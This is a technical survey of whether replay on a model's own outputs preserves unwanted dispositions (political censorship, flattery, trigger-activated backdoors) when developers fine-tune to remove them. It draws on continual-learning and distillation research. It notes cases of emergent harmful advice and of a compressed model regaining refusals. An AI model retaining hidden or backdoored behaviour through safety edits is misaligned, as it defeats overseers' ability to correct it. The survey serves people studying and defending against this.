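# Does Self-Generated Replay Preserve Unwanted Dispositions During Safety Fine-Tuning?

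## How a model's own outputs hold it in place during a change

Self-generated replay is a method for retraining a language model without damaging it. A developer has the model generate text before retraining, then mixes that text with the new training material, so the model keeps training on examples of what it could already do. The method doesn't require the original training data, which developers outside the company that built the model seldom have. Even companies that publish a model's weights rarely disclose the data behind its safety training, as Fang, Zhou and Chen point out in *GR-SAP* (2026).

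Replay poses a problem when the retraining is meant to remove a fault, because the generated text is a sample of everything the old model did, including the fault. Whether replay preserves the fault along with the model's abilities depends partly on simple mathematics and partly on the more complicated question of how neural networks generalise.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with public weights, avoided many questions that are politically sensitive in China. Microsoft trained a version called *MAI-DS-R1* to try to remove this habit. It had DeepSeek-R1 generate reasoning and answers for about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported biases and 110,000 safety-related examples, then trained the model on the result. On 3,300 test prompts about blocked topics, the share of answers that Microsoft counted as uncensored rose from 30.7% to 99.3%, while scores for general knowledge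 and mathematics stayed about the same. R1-1776, an earlier edit of DeepSeek-R1 by the search company Perplexity, did about as well on the blocked topics (99.1%), but its accuracy on school mathematics problems in Chinese fell from 88.0% to 79.6%, and it complied with harmful requests in 48.1% of test cases, compared with 44.1% for the original.

When DeepSeek-R1 refuses a question, its usual response can't serve as an example of answering it. Microsoft must have either elicited different answers from the model or discarded the refusals, but its model card doesn't describe this step of the recipe. Microsoft set out to keep the original model's reasoning intact, and it warns in the card that the new model may retain biases from the original.

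A *disposition* is a tendency that shows up across many prompts, such as avoiding Chinese politics or flattering users. A *safety edit* is further training meant to remove or change a disposition while leaving the rest of the model as it was. In October 2026, two small firms, Interpretic AI and Hirundo, each released a modified version of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Interpretic AI targeted political censorship, and Hirundo had found that the security of the code the model wrote varied with the client named in the instructions. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) found no third-party replication of either company's measurements as of 1 November.

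### Forgetting, replay and the frozen copy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and it generates text by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. *Fine-tuning* continues training a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each step adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the examples more probable. Since all the model's behaviours depend on the same weights, fine-tuning usually also changes behaviours the developer did not intend to change.

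A model can lose earlier abilities when it is fine-tuned on new material, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's October 2025 essay *On-Policy Distillation*, the lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small chat model, on internal company documents. The model's score on a standard test of following instructions fell from 85% to 45%.

*Replay* counters this by mixing examples of the earlier behaviour into the new training. The original data would be the best source. If it isn't available, a developer saves a *frozen copy* of the model from before the change and has the copy generate the examples. Thinking Machines Lab had the unmodified Qwen3-8B answer prompts from a public chat dataset, and made these answers 30% of the training mixture. The instruction-following score then fell only to 79%.

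*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) used the same approach at a larger scale to adapt a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model to Welsh and to British norms. The unmodified model generated 22% of the training samples. The model's Welsh improved a good deal, while the rate at which it completed harmful tasks fell only slightly, from 78.6% to 73.4% with reasoning off and from 55.4% to 53.8% with it on. Drayson was not trying to change that rate, and comparing the original and finished models cannot show whether replay kept it stable. But a developer who judged the procedure by how little it changed other behavior would count this stability as a success.

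Replay of this kind is a form of *distillation*, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is the frozen copy. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) describes the two main variants in the context of machine translation. In *logit distillation*, which the paper calls word-level, the student learns to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token at each position. In *sequence distillation*, the teacher generates whole texts and the student trains on them as ordinary data, so at each position it learns only from the token the teacher generated.

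In both variants the text can come from the teacher. In *on-policy* training, the student generates an answer and then receives a correction on it. Drayson also calls the frozen copy's text on-policy, because the student and the copy begin as the same model. This is exact only at the start, since after the first updates the student has drifted from the copy and would no longer generate the same text.

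### What the replay loss measures

*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Write π for the frozen copy, θ for the model in training, and π(x) and θ(x) for the probabilities that they give to a text x. Then

KL(π‖θ) = Σ π(x) log π(x) − Σ π(x) log θ(x),

with both sums running over all possible texts. The first sum involves only the frozen copy, so training cannot alter it. The second, with its minus sign, is the average of −log θ(x) over texts drawn from the frozen copy. But −log θ(x) is just the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the text x. So training on text sampled from the frozen copy amounts, on average and up to a constant, to minimising the KL divergence from the old model to the new one. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, derive this result for replay, and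 Kim and Rush had already written the objective in its sampled form. It holds equally for each prompt taken separately, when the developer supplies the prompts and the frozen copy only the answers.

At the first step of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the divergence between them is zero and replay on average changes nothing. Once the new material has moved the model, replay pulls it back toward the old probabilities. The formula weights each output x only by how often the frozen copy produces it, regardless of whether x is a correct proof, a polite refusal or a piece of flattery.

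Marek and colleagues define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, and show in small models that replay nearly eliminates it. By that definition, removing a disposition is a case of forgetting, so a method that prevented all forgetting would also prevent the removal on the kinds of inputs its examples covered. Thinking Machines Lab accurately describes the frozen copy's answers as "reinforcing the model's original behavior".

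The same problem can affect how researchers measure an edit's side effects. *Unlearning* methods try to delete particular knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, and researchers want to know what else they disturb. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) measures this as the KL divergence between the original and edited models' outputs on general instructions, and reports a divergence 40% lower than the next best method's. This measure is sensible when the rest of the model is sound, but if the rest contains a second fault, an edit that leaves that fault alone will score better than one that happens to repair it.

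The identity holds only if the replay text is a fair sample, drawn with the frozen copy's own probabilities (at temperature 1) and with no selection afterwards. Kim and Rush instead trained on the results of beam search, which looks for the single most probable output. For German to English, that output carried on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. For a disposition, the difference between the two methods could be large. Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers and the frozen copy gives the unwanted one 40% of the time. Fair sampling will put the unwanted answer in 40% of the replay, whereas always taking the likelier answer will leave it out. If the frozen copy gave the unwanted answer 60% of the time, always taking the likelier answer would put it in all of the replay.

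Training a model on its own samples leaves it unchanged only on average. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B only on its own unfiltered samples, the model's instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. The lab suggests that each finite batch differs a little from the true distribution, so training on it moves the model slightly, and these errors build up. Over many generations of models, such errors contribute to model collapse, in which models lose rare outputs and then variety. Marek and colleagues also find that sampled tokens give a noisier signal than the frozen copy's full probabilities, although the two agree in expectation. Replay therefore holds a model only roughly in place. An unwanted disposition might weaken in the same way as instruction following did, but Thinking Machines Lab didn't measure this.

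### A worked example

Take one prompt to which the model can give either a wanted or an unwanted answer. The frozen copy gives the unwanted answer at rate p. The developer has written edit data in which the unwanted answer appears at rate t, usually zero. Of the training examples for this prompt, a share a is replay and the remaining 1 − a is edit data. The unwanted answer then makes up a fraction

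m = (1 − a)t + ap

of all the examples. If q is the new model's rate of unwanted answers, the average loss is −m log q − (1 − m) log(1 − q). Setting its derivative to zero gives q = m. The best the model can do is to reproduce the mixture, a point that Kim and Rush also make about training on a blend of real and teacher-generated translations.

Suppose p is 40% and t is zero. If replay supplies a tenth of the examples, Fang and colleagues' default, the model still gives the unwanted answer 4% of the time. If replay supplies half, the rate is 20%. A larger share of replay better protects the model's abilities, but the rate of unwanted answers rises in proportion to that share.

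However, a is the share of replay at this prompt, not in the whole dataset. If a developer writes edit data for one set of prompts and takes replay from another, a = 0 on the first set and a = 1 on the second. The formula then gives complete removal on the edited prompts, while the rate on the replayed prompts stays at 40%. An evaluation that used only the edited prompts would miss the problem.

Most prompts that a model will receive are in neither set, and the formula doesn't cover them. It also assumes that training can set the probabilities for each prompt independently and that training runs until it reaches the optimum. Neither is true of a neural network, where training on one prompt changes the answers to others, and this effect can be very broad. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models only on insecure code,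 and the models then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. One model responded to a remark about boredom by suggesting expired medications.

Replay can also protect abilities that it does not rehearse. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to classify the stance of Chinese texts, then tested it on four tasks that appeared in neither the new data nor the replay. Without replay, average accuracy on those tasks fell by 4.34 percentage points. With replay that the frozen model had generated for four other tasks, it rose by 1.07 points. An unwanted disposition might be protected in the same way, in which case the edit and the replay would have opposing effects on every prompt that neither covers. The experiment did not include such a disposition, and no formula of this kind can predict which effect would be stronger.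 The hardest case is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, because ordinary edit data and ordinary replay may both lack the trigger.

### Ways round the formula

Filtering the replay can lower the rate of unwanted answers, but only if the filter is built to recognise them. Suppose a filter removes nine in ten of the unwanted answers and none of the wanted ones. Of every hundred replay answers, 4 unwanted and 60 wanted remain, so p drops from 40% to about 6%, and an even mixture of replay and edit data gives a new rate of 3% instead of 20%. Fang and colleagues take a similar approach, using a separate safety model to find unsafe answers in the replay and then revising them. In one of their procedures, Cho and colleagues checked the format of the frozen model's answers but not their correctness. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a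 check like that would let through every unwanted answer in the example.

Logit distillation makes cleaning harder because the student learns to match the frozen copy's probabilities, which can still carry a fault that has been removed from the text. For example, if the fault is a needless refusal and the developer deletes every refusal from the replay text, the frozen copy might still give about 40% of its probability to words that open a refusal at the first position of each remaining answer. A developer who prefers full probabilities because they are less noisy would have to correct them too, or use a teacher without the fault.

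The direction of the divergence also matters. Replay minimises the *forward* KL, from the old model to the new. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that this penalises a student for giving low probability to any output that is likely under the teacher. On-policy distillation commonly uses the *reverse* KL, from the new model to the old, which penalises a student for generating outputs that are unlikely under the teacher and ignores teacher behaviours that the student never exhibits.

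In the two-answer example, suppose an edit has reduced the unwanted answer's probability to q = 0.01, while the frozen copy still gives it p = 0.40. The pull back towards the old rate is the slope of the loss against the log-odds of the unwanted answer. Under forward KL, this is p − q = 0.39. Under reverse KL, it is q(1 − q) times the gap in log-odds, or about 0.04. Both losses reach their minimum only when the old rate returns, but the pull under reverse KL is about one-ninth as strong here, and it approaches zero as the unwanted answer becomes rarer. An edit that had thoroughly removed a disposition before on-policy distillation began would therefore have a better chance of surviving it. This prediction comes from a toy model with two answers and one prompt, and it needs testing.

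Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means a high probability of desirable behaviour from the teacher's point of view. But when the teacher is a frozen copy with a fault, the fault counts as desirable by that standard.

### Keeping, passing on and returning

Studies of model outputs and unwanted dispositions address at least three questions, and readers can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

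*Keeping* concerns a model that already has the disposition when the edit begins. To test whether replay preserves the disposition, researchers would run the same safety edit with and without replay and compare the rates of unwanted behaviour on the edited prompts, the replayed prompts and prompts from neither set. Few published experiments make this comparison.

In *passing on*, a student that lacks the disposition trains on the outputs of a teacher that has it. Staunstrup (2026), in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* for the Swedish news site Realtid, reports research showing that a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers can inherit some of its silences on sensitive subjects. A positive result is also some evidence about keeping. If outputs can give a disposition to a model that never had it, they can probably help preserve it in a model that does, although in that case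 the edit data pushes the other way. A negative result is much weaker evidence about keeping, because the model in a safety edit starts with weights that already produce the behaviour, and replay only has to stop them from changing.

*Returning* means that a disposition removed by an edit later comes back. This can happen without replay or even further training. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compares two versions of a 70-billion-parameter R1-1776, one at full precision and one compressed by storing each weight in 8 bits. The compressed version refused ten clusters of politically sensitive topics, while the full-precision version refused none. Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision version but was serving customers the compressed one, a mistake it had corrected by 8 April 2025. A test on the day of the edit cannot detect this kind of fragility, so He and colleagues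 score immediate removal, durability under further training and retained ability separately.

After the fine-tuning on company documents, Thinking Machines Lab repaired most of the remaining damage to instruction following by on-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, which raised the score from 79% to 83%. The lab proposes alternating the two steps indefinitely, so that a model learns something new and then recovers its old behaviour from an earlier version. If one of the learning steps were a safety edit, the earlier version would still have the unwanted disposition, and the recovery step could pass it back to the edited model. How far the disposition returned would depend partly on how often the edited model still produced the behaviour, because the distillation loss, reverse KL, acts only on text that model generates.

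## Pseudo-rehearsal and generative replay in small networks

In the 1990s, researchers began training networks on their own outputs to prevent the kind of forgetting that Thinking Machines Lab later measured in Qwen3-8B. The networks had a few dozen units and learned simple sums or arbitrary pairs of bit patterns, so the researchers could check exactly what a network had learned before further training and how much it retained afterward.

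*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment by McCloskey and Cohen that drew attention to the problem. They taught a network the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, and then the 17 that include a two. Within five rounds of the new training, the network's accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten rounds and zero by the fifteenth.

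A score of zero on the old items didn't always mean that the old learning was gone. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that such networks often relearned the items very quickly when retrained on them, although later work showed that some forgetting is more thorough. Safety edits call for similar caution, because a model that never shows the unwanted disposition in testing may still be able to relearn it quickly.

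In 1995 Robins introduced *pseudo-rehearsal*, an early form of replay that needs only the trained network:

1. Train the network on the old items.
2. Feed it random inputs and record its output for each. A random input and its recorded output make up a *pseudopattern*.
3. Train the network on the new items and the pseudopatterns together, and stop when it has learned the new items.
4. Before the next set of items arrives, generate fresh pseudopatterns, which now reflect everything learned so far.

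Pseudo-rehearsal forgot much less than training on the new items alone, French reports, though it did less well than rehearsal with the original items.

No step in pseudo-rehearsal uses the correct answers to the old items. Robins and Frean (1998), in *Local Learning Algorithms for Sequential Tasks in Neural Networks*, suggest that the method works so well because it acts directly on the function the network has learned, not on how the network represents that function internally. That function includes any errors the network has learned. If a network had learned that 7 + 1 is 9, feeding it 7 + 1 would yield a pseudopattern with the answer 9, and training on that pseudopattern would help preserve the error. Pseudopatterns record the function only at the random inputs, and French lists how to choose better inputs as an open question.

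### Copying between two networks

In the late 1990s French built a system in which one network learns new items, another stores older knowledge, and the two exchange pseudopatterns. The exchange gradually compressed the stored knowledge into fewer active units. Ans and Rousset independently developed a similar system, which *Neural networks with a self-refreshing memory* (2000) tests in detail. They also changed how the networks generate pseudopatterns. Each network learned to reconstruct its input as well as to produce an answer. Starting from a random pattern, they fed the reconstruction back in five times before recording anything, which moved the pattern towards those the network had learned.

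Ans and Rousset taught a network of 60 units 916 additions in decimal notation, followed by 229 additions in octal (base 8). During the octal training, the network alternated between one new sum and one pseudopattern from the storage network. Its score on the decimal sums dipped and then returned to 100%, whereas without pseudopatterns it forgot a substantial part of them. When they skipped the feedback loop and recorded the network's answers to raw noise, the network couldn't learn octal addition at all. They attribute this failure to noise in the pseudopatterns. Poor replay might similarly obstruct safety fine-tuning, even if it doesn't preserve the unwanted disposition.

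Ans and Rousset avoided direct conflict between old and new answers. In decimal, 5 + 7 is 12, but in octal it is 14, so they added two bits to every input to indicate the notation. The network could then learn the new answer and keep the old one. A safety edit usually has no such label, because the new answer has to replace the old one on the same prompt. A developer therefore can't infer from the recovery of decimal addition whether edit data or replay would determine the network's answer when the two conflict.

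Ans and Rousset also tested whether pseudopatterns have to resemble the old items. They taught the first network 20 arbitrary pairs of 32-bit patterns and had it generate pseudopatterns for an untrained second network. A filter removed the 87.3% of pseudopatterns that were close to any of the 20 pairs. The second network trained only on the remaining 12.7%, yet it learned all 20 pairs perfectly.

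This result suggests that deleting examples of the unwanted behaviour from replay may not be enough to remove it. The remaining examples may look nothing like the behaviour and still contain enough information about the old function to reproduce it. The formula in the worked example leaves out this effect. But the networks were tiny, and no edit data pushed the second network away from the 20 pairs.

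### A generator for the old inputs

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, applied the method to images by replacing random inputs with images from a learned *generator*. They trained the generator in competition with a network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. A separate network, the *solver*, classifies the images. When a new task arrives, the old generator produces images like those of earlier tasks, and the old solver labels them. A new generator and a new solver then train on these images together with the new data.

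With a again standing for the share of replay, the new solver S minimises

(1 − a) · E[ℓ(S(x), y)] + a · E[ℓ(S(x′), S_old(x′))].

E is an average, x is an image from the new task with correct label y, x′ is a generated image, and ℓ measures how far an answer is from its target. The targets in the replay term are the old solver's answers, not correct labels. If the old solver classifies a generated 4 as a 9, the new solver's target for that image is 9. Shin and colleagues test on real old images with their correct labels, so an inherited mistake lowers the test score even though training rewarded it.

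"Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay" begins with a chain of five solvers trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The first learned from real data, and each later solver started from scratch and learned only from its predecessor's replay. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.81% for the first solver to 98.56% for the fifth, but these totals can't show whether the two solvers misread the same images. A direct test of whether replay copies faults would compare their mistakes image by image.

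In a harder test, the solver saw only two digits at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. It completely forgot the earlier digits without replay. Replaying generated images worked almost as well as replaying real ones. The old solver labelled the real images too, so the solver trained on them, which Shin and colleagues treated as the upper bound, also learned to copy the old solver's judgements.

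Random noise paired with the old solver's responses didn't prevent forgetting. Ans and Rousset had prevented it using pseudopatterns far from the old items, but their pseudopatterns came from the feedback loop and their network was much smaller. Whether replay on one kind of input preserves behaviour on another evidently depends on the network and on how the inputs relate, so neither result shows whether it would in a language model.

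Each new generator trains partly on the old one's images, so it can also inherit flaws such as badly drawn or missing digits. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on the generator's quality, and performance fell somewhat when they repeated the two-digit test on photographs of house numbers. When they trained solvers on handwritten digits and then on house numbers, or the reverse, the solver without replay did slightly better on the second task than the one with replay.

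### One model as generator and solver

A language model can write both the questions and the answers for replay, so it needs no separate generator. Sun, Ho and Lee (2019), in *LAMOL*, used the smallest version of GPT-2. They formatted every task as a passage, a question and an answer, and trained the model both to answer the question and to write the whole example when given a special token. Before each new task, the model wrote examples of the earlier tasks, usually 5% or 20% as many as the new task contained, and then trained on the old and new examples together.

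LAMOL discarded a generated example only if it didn't contain exactly one marker between question and answer, which removed at most 1% of them. It didn't check whether the content was true. One sample the paper lists as normal is a history passage in which the Gaddafi family moves to Egypt in 1856. The samples it lists as faulty belong to the wrong task, such as a film review where the token called for a database query. *RVAE-LAMOL* (2022) attributes the remaining gap between LAMOL and training on all tasks at once to such mismatches.

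Old tasks could also gradually disappear from the replayed data. If the model writes examples equal to 1% of each new task and uses the same token for every task, the first task makes up about 1% of the data during the second task but only about 0.01% during the third. Sun and colleagues countered this by giving each task its own token. A developer who freezes a new copy of the model after every edit might see a rarely sampled disposition fade in the same way, although a disposition that affects most answers would keep its share of the replayed data.

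LAMOL is now mainly of historical interest, because larger models can write training examples after seeing a few in the prompt. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024) use this ability in three steps. First, the base model, without any fine-tuning, reads two examples of an earlier task and writes new ones. The latest fine-tuned model then replaces the answers with its own. Finally, they cluster the results into 20 groups and keep the examples nearest the centre of each. They use the base model for the first step because fine-tuning on specific tasks tends to weaken a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

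The table gives the average score over all tasks at the end of training. Sun and colleagues used each task's own measure, and Huang and colleagues measured word overlap with reference answers, so scores are comparable only within a row. The real-data column shows results with 20% replay for LAMOL and a random 10% for self-synthesized rehearsal.

| Experiment | No replay | Self-generated replay | Real-data replay | All tasks at once |
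|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMOL, three tasks | 39.3 | 79.7 | 81.0 | 81.5 |
| LAMOL, five tasks | 51.5 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 76.6 |
| Self-synthesized rehearsal, five tasks (Llama-2-7b) | 19.03 | 52.16 | 50.32 | 53.05 |
| Self-synthesized rehearsal, ten tasks (Llama-2-7b) | 17.33 | 63.23 | 61.49 | 64.69 |

Real examples were usually more useful than generated ones in LAMOL. Over five tasks, replaying 5% of real data scored 74.5, slightly above replaying 20% of generated data, though generated data scored a point higher when Sun and colleagues reversed the task order. Self-synthesized rehearsal outperformed real-data replay in both rows of its results, while using only 1% of the real data as prompt examples.

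Huang and colleagues replace the base model's answers with the latest model's because some of the base model's answers may be unreliable and the latest model's preserve what it has learned. In a safety edit, however, the latest model has the fault. If it flatters users and the base model doesn't, this step would add flattery to the replay data. Keeping only examples near the centre of each group would probably favour common kinds of prompt, so a disposition that appears only on unusual prompts might get little rehearsal.

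These experiments, from the addition networks to the language models, measured performance on old tasks. They show that replaying a network's own outputs can preserve its earlier behaviour during later training, but the researchers didn't give a model an unwanted disposition and then try to remove it during replay.

*Self-Evolving Pseudo-Rehearsal for Catastrophic Forgetting with Task Similarity in LLMs* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces SERS, a later method that changes where the replayed answers come from. SERS creates varied prompts by masking parts of the text and filling in templates. It then produces answers by blending the base model's predictions with the fine-tuned model's outputs, which keeps them from becoming too specialised. The loss also has a term that tightens or relaxes the constraint on the model according to how similar the tasks are. Across several models and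 tasks, SERS reduced forgetting by more than two percentage points compared with strong pseudo-rehearsal methods. Blending in the base model's predictions might also weaken a disposition in the replay if it arose during fine-tuning and the base model lacks it, but would not help with one that the base model already had.

*Talking to Yourself* (2026) takes the simpler approach of mixing the model's own text into the fine-tuning data unprocessed, so the model also trains on any unwanted answers in that text.

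## Language models that generate their own replay data

Most of the methods so far prompt a model with examples, task names or a chat format before collecting its text. Marek and colleagues instead gave their models only a single opening token and used the resulting text in place of the original training data.

Their smallest model had 2 million parameters and learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1000, which keeps only the last three digits of a sum. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it. Accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed without this replay, but they detected no forgetting when they used it. The two addition tasks can have different answers for the same numbers, since 700 + 600 is 1300 in ordinary addition and 300 modulo 1000. But each problem starts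 with the name of its task, so the model could keep both answers, as Ans and Rousset's network did with decimal and octal sums, and never had to replace an old answer to an unchanged prompt.

Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, then for several passes on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model mathematics but made it worse at predicting web pages. Replay prevented most of this damage, and replaying the model's own samples worked about as well as replaying real web pages. They also tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, the model learned less mathematics and forgot more than with ordinary fine-tuning, so training only a few added weights may not limit side effects.

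In these runs, the replay loss counted ten times as much as the loss on new data. For a prompt that both kinds of data cover, this weighting corresponds to a replay share of 10/11, or about 91%. In the worked example, where the frozen copy gives the unwanted answer 40% of the time, the new model would still give it about 36% of the time. The mathematics run probably avoided such a conflict between replay and new data because a model can usually distinguish web pages from mathematical text within a few words and fit both.

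The largest test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with about a billion parameters. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned it on roughly 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. They measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge. Because Meta has not published Llama's training data, Marek and colleagues compared replay sampled from the model with substitute text from the training data of OLMo 3, an open model. The results depended on which loss they applied to the replay.

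### Full probabilities and borrowed text

Matching the frozen copy's full probabilities has the same average effect as training on its sampled tokens, but the updates from individual batches differ. Suppose the frozen copy and the new model both still give the unwanted answer 40% of the time. Matching full probabilities produces no update because the two models already agree, but training on a sampled answer always does. If the sampled answer is unwanted, which happens 40% of the time, the update raises the log-odds of the unwanted answer by an amount proportional to 0.6. Otherwise, it lowers them by an amount proportional to 0.4. These updates cancel on average but rarely within a small batch, and Marek and colleagues' replay batches were by default a quarter the size of the batches of new data. They attribute the better results from full probabilities to this difference in noise.

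With the OLMo text, the two losses are no longer equivalent even on average. The ordinary training loss is minimised when the model reproduces the distribution of the borrowed text, which is not the old model's distribution. In the Verilog experiment, ordinary training on this text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning with no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model had to learn a second new kind of data. Matching probabilities avoids this problem because the loss compares the new model's prediction with the frozen copy's at each position in the text, and it is zero when they match, whoever wrote the text. With this loss, the OLMo text prevented forgetting as well as the model's own samples did.

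*Talking to Yourself* supports the finding about ordinary training. In its experiments, fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a mixture of language tasks lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems from 75.8% to 65.6%. Adding dialogues the model had written itself kept the score at 74.2%. Dialogues from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model kept it at 72.8%, but those from the older Llama-2-7B-Chat reduced it to 50.3%, below the result without replay.

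A developer making a safety edit could replay clean text written by people to try to avoid the frozen copy's faults. Ordinary training on this text would not directly reinforce those faults, but it could damage the model's abilities. Matching the frozen copy's probabilities on the same text would protect those abilities better, but the targets would still carry the frozen copy's faults.

### What a start token calls up

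Marek and colleagues chose a bare start token, the marker that opens every text in Llama's training, because they saw no good way to collect prompts representing everything the model had learned. Chat models typically train only on the assistant's replies, so they may also be poor at writing users' questions. The first three samples were the title of a clinical trial, a history of the Cinderella story and some Python code. These look like documents from the model's original training, even though Meta had since trained it to chat. (For the models they trained from scratch, Marek and colleagues instead began each sample with a token identifying the dataset.)

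A disposition such as flattery shows up mainly in replies to users, so replay of this kind would seldom rehearse it directly. That could help a developer who wants to remove flattery, but the replay would also not directly rehearse useful chat behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. The multiple-choice tests in the Verilog experiment measured neither kind of behaviour.

Other opening tokens produce different text. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes prompting OLMo 2 with the special tokens that mark chat turns. Many of the outputs were identical or very close to examples from the model's post-training, the later stage when developers teach it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Replay sampled this way would be much more likely to reflect dispositions acquired at that stage.

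Text generated from a nearly empty prompt can also cover subjects very unevenly. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave several families of models short prompts with no topic. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time, whereas the most common category for Llama models was literature, at 9.1%. Outputs often degenerated into repeated phrases. A few thousand such samples might contain almost nothing about Chinese politics, so training on them would barely rehearse a model's evasions on that subject.

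### The capacity limit

Even good replay cannot preserve everything if the model has no spare capacity for new material. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models of this type can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters holds at most about three megabytes. They trained a model of that size on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter, and compared it with a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using compute efficiently. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with replay to preserve their English.

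The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and changing the strength of the replay only changed how much it gained in one and lost in the other. In a wider set of runs, small or heavily trained models could not reach the Spanish target within 100 passes through the data when replay was strong, and they reached it with weak replay only by forgetting severely.

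Full storage may not be the whole explanation. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining made OLMo-1B perform worse after fine-tuning, and that weight changes of the same size did more damage in models pretrained for longer. This suggests that these models become fragile, whether or not their storage is full. Marek and colleagues didn't measure stored information directly, so their results can't rule this out. Model size matters under either explanation. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), the smallest models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining.

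A safety edit has to overwrite existing behaviour, so it may not need much spare capacity. Replacing evasive answers with direct ones, for example, removes one behaviour as it adds another, whereas learning Spanish mostly adds. But if replay also trains the model to keep its evasive answers on similar prompts, the model has to learn which prompts get which kind of answer, and it may lack the spare capacity to do so. When an edit with strong replay fails in a small, heavily trained model, the replay may have preserved the disposition, or the model may have been unable to absorb the edit. Repeating the edit in a larger model with the same disposition would help to separate these explanations.

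Overwriting what a model has learned can also damage its other knowledge, even when the model has extra capacity. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) taught GPT-2 models 2,000 facts, then 1,000 unrelated new ones, then 1,000 that contradicted the second group. Learning the contradictions badly damaged the models' recall of the original 2,000 facts, in both the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2. If dispositions behave like facts in this respect, removing one will tend to cause more side effects than teaching a new skill. Developers would then want stronger replay when removing a disposition, which is also when replay is most likely to preserve it.

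A low learning rate, which makes each update smaller, can reduce forgetting without using the old model's outputs. Marek and colleagues found that it helped with or without replay, though training needed proportionally more steps. Cho and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they taught a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to classify the stance of Chinese texts without replay. At a learning rate of one ten-millionth, the model gained 12 points on the new task and kept 97% of its earlier correct answers on other tasks. At a rate a hundred times higher, it kept only 33% and got worse at the new task too. A low learning rate also slows the removal of a disposition, but it adds no loss that favours the old behaviour.

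### Tasks left out of the replay

To test abilities left out of the replay, Cho and colleagues wrote descriptions of four tasks: general knowledge (MMLU), choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag), school mathematics (GSM8K) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ). The frozen model used these descriptions to write questions and answers for replay. Four other tasks appeared only in the final evaluation. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on each task, in percent, before and after training on the stance-classification data (C-STANCE), averaged over five runs.

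| Task | Before | No replay | Replay of one task | Real replay, four tasks | Self-generated replay, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE (new) | 52.44 | 80.21 | 80.18 | 80.30 | 80.29 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.70 | 81.60 | 81.00 | 88.10 | 88.00 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 60.94 | 55.40 | 56.90 | 61.00 | 61.20 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 83.59 | 79.60 | 80.10 | 84.10 | 84.25 |
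| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 32.03 | 30.30 | 30.30 | 34.50 | 35.10 |
| Mean change on the four held-out tasks | – | −4.34 | −3.99 | +0.86 | +1.07 |

Replaying a single task hardly helped the held-out tasks, but replaying four protected all of them and barely reduced performance on the new task. When the new task was MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, replaying all four tasks also protected held-out answers better than replaying either of two pairs. This was true for all three sizes of Qwen3 that Cho and colleagues tested.

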